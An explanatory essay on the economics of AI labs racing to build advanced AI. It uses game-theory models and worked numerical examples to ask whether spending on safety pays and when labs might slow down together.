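# Whether investing in safety pays for a lab racing to build advanced AI

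## The choice a lab faces and how a race is modelled

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, and each benefits from reaching a new level of capability before its rivals. This contest is known as an AI race. Its most ambitious goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thinking in most or all economically important tasks. The companies also invest in making their systems less likely to cause harm, which takes money, computing power and staff time, and sometimes causes months of delay. People disagree about whether a lab ever recovers this investment. Some argue that competition makes safety a losing investment. Others reply that holding back is profitable because a disaster would ruin the racers along with everyone else, or that customers pay more for a product they trust.

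A lab chooses between safety work and building its next model whenever it divides a limited stock of chips and researchers. A cluster of chips that runs safety tests for a month cannot train the next model during that month. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe what a company gives up for safety. It must pay for data collection, testing and research into how a system might fail or affect society. A safer product may also perform worse, as a self-driving car does under a speed limit, and a lab may have to turn down lucrative work, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. Delay hurts a company most where there is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from releasing a system before rivals. The early company ties in customers who find switching expensive, and it gets to scarce hardware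 and researchers first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, says a developer may lose market share to less cautious competitors while it runs additional tests.

Researchers call these losses of speed, money and performance the safety tax, or alignment tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to AGI, uses the term for safety testing that slows a developer down. The tax need not include a loss of performance. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes that a firm pays for safety data but that extra safety training never makes its model less useful. This is because the firm has already decided how cautious it wants the model to be, and more data only brings the model closer to that target.

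Investing in safety also brings several returns, which differ in when they arrive and who receives them. A more reliable product earns money as soon as it is on sale, though some of the gain goes to others. Tsoy models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the loss, and the provider gains from preventing such errors only through the access fee it can negotiate. The provider may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors of this sort but not catastrophes. A better reputation and smoother relations with regulators take longer to bring returns. A lab shares the regulatory benefit with its rivals, since careless products can lead to burdensome rules for the whole industry.

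Avoiding a disaster is probably the largest return, but it is also the last to arrive and the most widely shared. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on others an externality, and a lab leaves it out of its own calculation. For example, the developer of an image model does not pay for the harm to a person whose likeness appears in fake intimate images. Courts can shift some of that cost back to the developer, but Askell and colleagues note that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes.

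### A break-even example

An example with one lab and invented figures shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that safety work costs 10 (say, 10 million dollars) now and again in each of the next two years, and that it brings in 50 in year 5. In total, the lab spends 30 and receives 50. But it values money in five years less than money today, because it could invest today's money elsewhere in the meantime. The discount rate measures how much less. At 10% a year, 50 in year 5 is worth 50 ÷ 1.1⁵, or 31.0, today.

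A lab may also drop out of the race before the return arrives. The last column of the table accounts for this by assuming that a lab has an 80% chance each year of staying in the race, and that it has no further gains or losses once it drops out.

| Year | Payment | Value today at 10% | Value today with an 80% yearly chance of staying in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| 1 | −10 | −9.1 | −7.3 |
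| 2 | −10 | −8.3 | −5.3 |
| 5 | +50 | +31.0 | +10.2 |
| Total cost | | 27.4 | 22.6 |
| Total return | | 31.0 | 10.2 |

With discounting alone, the investment makes a net gain of 3.7. Adding a 20% yearly risk of dropping out turns that into a loss of 12.4. Expected costs fall a little, but the expected return falls much more, because the lab has only about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of surviving to year 5 to receive it. On these figures, the investment makes a loss once the yearly chance of survival falls below about 97%.

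Disaster risk compounds in the same way. It is usually measured by the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 2% a year leaves roughly a 90% chance of getting through five years. The part of the hazard that a lab cannot influence discourages spending that takes years to bring a return. It acts like a higher discount rate, because a catastrophe in year 3 prevents the lab from collecting anything in year 5. But any reduction in the hazard that comes from the lab's own work is the return on that work.

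*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the hurdle to slowing down into discounting, the hazard externality (the disaster risk that a lab imposes on others) and a part that comes from the contest itself. The example above leaves out most of the contest because it holds the lab's yearly chance of survival at 80% whether or not it spends on safety, though a rival might well use those months to pull ahead. Including that effect requires adding a second lab to the model.

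### Two labs and two games

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A model has players, a list of actions for each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good a combination of actions is for a player. In the table below, two equally capable labs each choose to invest in safety or cut it to go faster. The first number in each cell is Lab 1's payoff and the second is Lab 2's.

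| | Lab 2 invests | Lab 2 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 invests** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Lab 1 cuts** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Lab 1's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what Lab 2 does. If Lab 2 invests, Lab 1 gets 70 by cutting and 60 by investing. If Lab 2 cuts, Lab 1 gets 50 by cutting and 30 by investing. Cutting is better either way, and the same holds for Lab 2, so both cut. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. Each lab gets 50, but each would get 60 if both invested. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, the American research organisation.

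Suppose next that cutting safety makes a disaster more damaging to both labs, so each lab's payoff falls by a further 20 in every cell where at least one cuts.

| | Lab 2 invests | Lab 2 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 invests** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **Lab 1 cuts** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A lab now does better to invest if the other lab invests (60 against 50), but it still does better to cut if the other cuts (30 against 10). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both labs invest and one where both cut, and both labs prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag without a partner catches nothing.

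In the stag hunt, a lab should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating, given the probability that the other lab will too, is higher than its expected payoff from defecting (Askell and colleagues). With the numbers in the second table, Lab 1 should invest if it thinks the chance that Lab 2 will invest is above two in three. With those in the first table, Lab 1 should not invest, however likely Lab 2 is to do so. The stag hunt is therefore easier to fix than the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues point out that any change of payoffs or beliefs that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes that would solve a stag hunt would not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

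### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Both tables above follow a formula from *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). The players are two countries, with the United States and China in mind, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning; if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose the same amount, c, which stands for harm from misuse, loss of control or war. The report assigns no values to these variables. The tables set A at 100, B at 20 and x at one quarter, with c at 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and 30 in the stag hunt.

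The dividing line is short enough to write out. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, the wider family to which the stag hunt belongs, when the left side is smaller than c. The left side is the gain from accelerating while the other holds back: the extra chance of winning times the prize, meaning the extra value that goes to the winner. Here it comes to 0.25 × 80, or 20.

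The case for the prisoner's dilemma is that both powers currently see a large prize and have no agreed estimate of the risk. Abraham and colleagues argue that as long as both think coming first is worth the danger, each will accelerate for fear of what the other would do with a lead, and an attempt to agree on the slower pace will probably fail. This conclusion depends on both powers thinking this, so the paper's title is stronger than its result. A more robust finding is that racing is better for a country whose rival is already racing. That country bears c whatever it does, so c drops out of the comparison, and racing comes out ahead by the same 20 in both tables. The same cancellation occurs in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore hold a player back only while it believes that its rival may hold back too.

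Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, since real developers revise their plans. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and meanwhile the players earn income from ordinary AI products: C when both keep to the baseline pace, F for one that accelerates alone. If each side picks one pace and keeps it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

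With the prisoner's dilemma numbers and a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint holds if the cautious player earns about 1.1 more per round than the one that speeds up. If that chance is 50%, the cautious player would have to earn 10 more. Ordinary profits therefore matter more when AGI is further off, but this favours restraint only if caution increases those profits, and the report leaves open whether it does.

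Applying these models to companies takes some care. The RAND paper assumes that governments steer their firms, that both sides have the same information and that speed always adds risk. It concedes that early accidents might cause a backlash that makes the faster side lose its lead. Treating the two sides as equally strong is another simplification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that also deals with states, finds situations in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race. A lab can also do more than choose between two speeds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can each choose any pace, from a full stop to a sprint, at every moment.

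### The case for a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept that the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing irrational for three reasons. A rival that foresees the advantage may attack before the project is finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be ruinous. And whoever commanded the system could take over their own country. A state that takes these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody build the system, itself included, and will hold back if it trusts the other state to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma, another term for the stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that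 the other will, so they think that far from perfect inspection could sustain a treaty.

The threshold is only as reliable as the payoffs, which the two authors chose rather than estimated. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, warns readers to put little weight on the numbers in its tables beyond their order. The argument is also somewhat weaker when the players are labs. Labs don't expect missile strikes from competitors, so for them the case rests mainly on loss of control.

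*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case about companies as well as states and reduces it to one ratio. Let W be the gain from winning with a system that stays under control, D the loss if the system doesn't stay under control, and q the probability of that loss. A joint pause has a payoff of zero, so building alone is better than a joint pause only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is below W ÷ (W + D) and a stag hunt when q is above it. For a player who thinks disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is a 10% risk. If the two are equally large, it is 50%.

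One reader objected that the head of a lab might see victory as the way to escape ageing and death, which would make W enormous. The essay's author thought few government officials reason like this but allowed that lab chief executives very well might. In another combination of payoffs, known as a deadlock, both players do better if both race than if neither does. The essay mentions this only in passing, because it arises at low risks of disaster and does not change the threshold. The RAND model produces a deadlock only if the shared cost c is negative, which Abraham and colleagues call implausible. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is nevertheless a deadlock when there is no risk of disaster, since two players who always cut safety earn 68 each and two who never do earn 59 each. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome for the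 pair only when the risk that each runs by cutting safety passes about 13%.

Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, even in a catastrophe that kills millions. Suppose a lab cares only about profit, and winning would double the company's value while disaster would wipe it out. Then W and D are equal, and the lab is in a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 50%. An executive at the same lab who counts their own life and everyone else's among the losses could be in a stag hunt at a risk of 1%.

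## The case that competition makes safety a losing investment

In the prisoner's dilemma, two equally strong labs each choose whether to invest in safety or cut it. Real labs differ in strength and choose how much safety to keep. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice and finds that a lab can know the danger, stand to suffer from it as much as anyone, and still end up worse off if it takes more care.

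### Racing to the Precipice

In the model, every lab has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Each lab chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so raising safety by 0.1 always lowers the score by 0.1. The lab with the highest score wins and builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every lab equally.

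A lab gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the lab gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the lab dislikes a rival's win. Enmity ranges from 0, where the lab doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that an enmity of 0.4 makes another firm's win 40% as bad as a disaster. A company that earns nothing from coming second has a high enmity even if it is friendly with the winner.

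Suppose that two labs know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, which leaves it with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the laggard. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's project succeeds with probability s. The laggard gains by overtaking if

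s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader keeps as much safety as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake it, which gives a safety level of Δ ÷ e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 while keeping the same lead raises safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for any number of labs, with Δ as the gap between the top two labs.

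In the example with an enmity of 0.5, full safety is a losing investment for the leader. If the leader insisted on it, the laggard would overtake with a safety level just under 0.7, raising its own expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.7 and leaving the leader with about 0.35. By settling for a safety level of 0.6, the leader wins and gets 0.6, about 0.25 more. Yet both labs do worse in this equilibrium than if both chose full safety. The leader gets 0.6 instead of 1, and the laggard gets 0.3 instead of 0.5.

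Armstrong and colleagues suggest that labs might reach this point gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. But *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that their model is static, so its labs, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, can't watch a rival and respond.

Adding labs usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two tend to be closer together. The model draws each lab's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. When µ and enmity are both 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two labs and a sixth with five. Under the paper's formula, the average chance of disaster is then 67% with two labs and 83% with five. Merging labs would reduce the danger for the same reason.

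### What labs know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* states in its abstract that the danger grows as labs learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table shows the average chance of disaster with two labs, calculated using the paper's formulas.

| | No lab knows any capability | Each lab knows only its own | Every lab knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
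| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when a lab doesn't know any lab's capability, including its own. Such a lab has an even chance of winning and cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A lab that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. If all capabilities are public, the risk comes from closely matched labs.

In the bottom row, publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than leaving each lab to know only its own, which contradicts the abstract. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can reduce the risk when enmity and µ are both low. Their result on the number of labs also has an exception when each lab knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two labs to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if µ is 1, but lowers it slightly, from 4.7%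 to 4.0%, if µ is 4. Only weak labs take risks in this setting, and a weak lab is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a more favourable result for openness. Their players are states, and the one with the higher score only has better odds of winning. The first player's chance is

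1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the result is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the lab with the highest score is certain to win, and the model becomes the same as the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Learning a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. Players compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety to get ahead when they discover that they are close. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. At m = 6, a player with a lead of 0.1 in score wins about 65% of the time.

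Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with two Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States, believing it was behind, built quickly and had 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also spurred the Americans on, but by publicly revealing that the race to put a satellite into orbit was close. They launched their own within four months. The cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because they mostly show how fast each side built and show little about how much safety it gave up.

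A wide gap between the leader and the laggard may not make a race safer when the rivals are bitter enemies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery-Xu and colleagues model when states deploy risky technologies. A moderately hostile laggard in their model holds back unless it catches up with the leader, but when enmity is high, a wider gap increases the risk.

### Winning by a hair

Critics of *Racing to the Precipice* object that its bleak result comes from letting the highest score win with certainty. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard's safety level in equilibrium is 0.3. The two labs' scores are then equal, and the leader wins only because the model breaks the tie in its favour. Any further precaution would make the leader lose the race. A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, describes this as a cliff, where a lab gives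 up an infinitesimal amount of safety and gains a finite prize.

The post replaces the cliff with a smooth change in the odds and derives a general test. A lab should move resources from safety to capabilities only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

Suppose two equal labs both have full safety and an enmity of 1, so the right-hand side is 1. One lab cuts its safety by a tenth. If this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, both relative changes are 10%, and the lab roughly breaks even. But if the highest score always wins, the same cut raises its chance from 50% to 100%. The left-hand side is then only 0.1, so the lab gains from the cut.

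The next table shows how luck changes the race with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1. The figures are numerical solutions of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model with public information.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a score lead of 0.1 wins | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 58% | 6% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.46 | 0.26 | 64% | 61% |
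| 20 | 88% | 0.28 | 0.06 | 82% | 76% |
| Highest score always wins | 100% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 100% | 70% |

A little luck increases the risk, though enough luck removes nearly all of it. At m = 20, the laggard takes almost no precautions and still wins 18% of the time. The risk falls below the original 70% only when m is less than about 10, and at m = 6 it is still 61%.

In this model, two equal labs each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × enmity), capped at 1. At an enmity of 1, they keep full safety only if m is 2 or less. With the cliff, close rivals would drop to no safety at all, so the objection is right that the cliff exaggerates the race to the bottom between them. But even without it, investing in safety pays only if cutting corners gains a lab very little.

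How much an AI lab would gain by cutting corners is hard to estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that a race's decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* sets its measure of the contest's sensitivity to fit an assumed pace of research. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect players to see a race as more decisive once they are confident about how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then invested heavily in the Manhattan Project. By the same reasoning, a lab that is confident more computing power will bring more capability will probably act as though the race is decisive.

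Roussel and colleagues also use smooth odds, and they allow a disaster to be worse than losing to the most hated rival. Each state in their model either pauses or races, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. When two equally strong states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, a joint pause is stable only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Otherwise, both race. That threshold assumes odds equivalent to m = 10, and it falls to 0.8 at m = 5, where luck matters more. A state should pause while its rival races only if the ratio is above 8.9 at m = 10, or 2.2 at m = 5.

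Two further points favour the pessimists. First, Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, although a losing lab may run dangerous tests of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both players' precautions matter equally and find that each player then relies on the other's. If enmity is 1 and no one knows any capability, each cuts its safety to half of what it would otherwise have been. Second, a reader of the forum post doubted that the finish line causes most of the trouble, because a lab must keep showing profitable results to pay for a large research team. On this view, the race resembles hundreds of short rounds in which each gain in capability brings more resources, and a smooth finish would not remove that pressure.

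### The suicide region

Safety can also lose out at the very end of the race, when the technology is ready and the only question is who deploys it first. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this moment for two players with AGI in reach. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and creates value V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader the rest. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The payoffs are

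Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Moving first is better whenever V is above I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. A player who considered deployment on its own merits would require V to exceed a higher threshold, (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

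Suppose that a system has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, a disaster costs each player 200, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each player will try to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, even though deployment is worth the risk only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. With a prize of 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so both want to lead. If a disaster costs 400 instead, the expected losses are 50 and 80. The leader is still 30 better off than the follower, and the "suicide region", where players race to deploy at an expected loss, now extends up to a prize of 112.5.

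For this reason Tan doubts that a limited disaster would frighten the players into caution. They might conclude that D is larger than they had thought, but D has no effect on who wants to move first. They might also draw other lessons, which this argument doesn't cover. If an accident convinced both players that the system was 50% likely to be safe instead of 80%, the threshold for moving first would rise from 12.5 to 20, which is still too low to stop them at a value of 50.

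An accident could even speed up the race if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%. If D is 200, it would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because it expects to lose 50 if it leads and 80 if it follows. A larger D widens that difference. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by saying they need to get ahead of less trustworthy rivals.

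Private liability changes the result because only the leader pays it. If a leader whose system causes a disaster owes an additional penalty, the penalty reduces only the leader's payoff, so it does not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 150 raises the threshold for moving first from 12.5 to 50. Tan's "double liability rule" sets the penalty at twice D, or 400, which raises the threshold to 112.5, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together.

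Nobody could collect such a penalty after a catastrophe, so Tan proposes that the leader deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. A certain forfeit can be much smaller than a penalty that applies only after a disaster. In the example, losing 30 for certain deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 150. Even so, Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Liability works better for accidents that society would survive. A player who expects to lose everything by coming second may also forfeit the deposit and deploy anyway.

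Sharing the prize reduces the gain from being first. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 44% of the value for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a similar arrangement in which every lab promises to give part of an enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* has a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, and the labs pledge half the prize to causes whose gain they value 40% less than their own. The leader's safety rises from 0.30 to 0.48. It gives up a fifth of the prize's value, but its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38 because the project is more likely to succeed. However, the labs have to trust the pledge, and a winner with transformative AI might be powerful enough to break it.

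The objection to letting a tiny lead decide the race also applies to Tan's model, where a player who hesitates loses the whole prize. If a hesitating player still had a 40% chance of winning, the threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, and neither player would rush to deploy for a prize worth 50. As in RAND's model, the cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy anyway. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. If both players could wait, each would get 0 in the example by waiting and lose 10 by deploying.

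## The case that avoiding a shared disaster makes slowing down profitable

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a shared disaster has no effect on who wants to move first, because each player expects its rival to deploy anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, doesn't assume this. It models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment, to examine when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. The paper finds that the firms can keep to a slower pace if the danger of racing outweighs the profit growth they jointly give up. Slowing down here means pacing, which is holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026.

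### How the model works

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a full stop, and 1, a sprint. One unit of time at full speed adds one unit of capability. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate rises or stays level as the gap grows. Models above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up, even if firms pause.

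A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability).

The parameter α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability raises its own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by 10%. If both gain 0.1, each earns 11% more. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so firms that advance together both benefit. They also assume that the discount rate, r, is higher than α − β, which keeps the value of future profits finite.

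Firms that race always go at full speed. When two pacing firms are level on the threshold, both move at speed g, which keeps them there without risk. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to close the gap, and the leader picks the most profitable speed given that the other is racing.

When two tied firms start on the threshold, pacing forever is worth

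1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

to each of them, for every unit of profit it currently earns. Racing makes profits grow faster, at α − β instead of g(α − β), but exposes them to disaster. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth

1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ).

If the hazard rises with distance, λ in this formula becomes the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

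Both firms do better by slowing down together than by racing if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up by doing so. A leader whose rival never slows down gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. It gains from slowing down alone only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

### The example with two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and a safety speed of 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.

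| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only. Tied firms on the threshold cannot keep pacing. |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both possible. |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing. Racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, with the firms starting from a tie, each firm's payoff is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40, if both pace and 1 ÷ 2.9, or 0.345, if both race. Both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but that alone does not make pacing stable. The next table gives one firm's payoff if each firm had to choose a speed at the start and keep it forever, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold.

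| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces forever** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Firm races forever** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms would race if they couldn't change speed later. Pacing becomes possible because they can. If one firm speeds up, the other sees it and starts racing too, so the first firm gets 0.345 instead of 0.417, which is less than the 0.400 it had by pacing. The threat to race back is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that will always race.

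Fudenberg and Koh also prove this for a wider class of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Two firms can then keep pacing if and only if each would always rather pace than have both race. They use a grim trigger strategy, in which both firms pace until either departs from the path, and then both race forever.

### Why restraint can fail when both firms want it

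The same threat can also keep both firms racing. Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has 0.1. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. If both firms then pace, the leader's total payoff is 0.370. But if the rival keeps racing and the leader starts racing again, the leader gets 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing throughout. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing will therefore not slow down, even though both firms would do better by pacing.

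If the leader slows down, it gains 7% of its value when the rival catches up and then slows down too, and loses only 1.5% when the rival doesn't reciprocate. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will reciprocate. The risk is limited because the leader can see what the rival does and go back to racing.

Some heads of labs have said they would prefer a joint slowdown. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Their answers fit the middle region of the model, where the problem is coordination. But they are weak evidence, because nobody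 had arranged such a pause and the answers committed neither company to anything.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large lead makes restraint harder in the middle region. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold slows down only if its lead is below about 0.29, even if it is sure that the rival will also slow down after catching up, because a longer wait would give up too much growth. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead. A large lead has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where it lets the leader take precautions without losing the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody ever wins outright, and slowing down lets the follower erode the leader's profits.

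A firm that is tied with a racing rival has even less reason to slow down alone. Because the rival's model still sets the frontier, slowing down loses the firm profit without reducing the danger. This is the 0.256 in the table.

### Patience and the speed of safety

More patient firms are more willing to pace if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. The worst danger then comes late in a race, and patient firms give those later years more weight. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises in a straight line, at a slope that gives an effective hazard of 0.9. At that slope, halving the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the effective hazard to 1.26, above the upper cutoff. Doubling the rate from 3 to 6 lowers the effective hazard to 0.53, barely enough for pacing. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect which region the firms are in.

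Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If the safety speed in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly, and the effective hazard falls from 0.90 to 0.26. The cutoffs fall further, to 0.1 and 0.2, so the hazard is now above both and racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance from the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

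Greater rivalry can also make pacing easier to sustain. Under a constant hazard, increasing rivalry (β) lowers the lower cutoff and leaves the upper one unchanged, which widens the range where either pacing or racing is possible. This is because firms that mostly take profit from each other gain little when both race, but each still has a strong reason to race if the other does.

The example's rates do not describe AI companies well. Its unit of time is arbitrary, but if firms discount profits at 10% a year, its discount rate of 3 means each unit is 30 years. The effective hazard is then 3% a year, and two racing firms increase their profits by only about 3% a year.

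Invented figures closer to a lab's situation illustrate the same formulas. Suppose that a year of a lab's own full-speed progress triples its profit (α = 1.1), a year of its rival's progress cuts that profit by 63% (β = 1), and the discount rate is 20% a year. Safety advances at half speed, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 10% a year. This hazard lies between the cutoffs of 5% and 55% a year, so both pacing and racing are possible outcomes. Pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit, and racing is worth 5.

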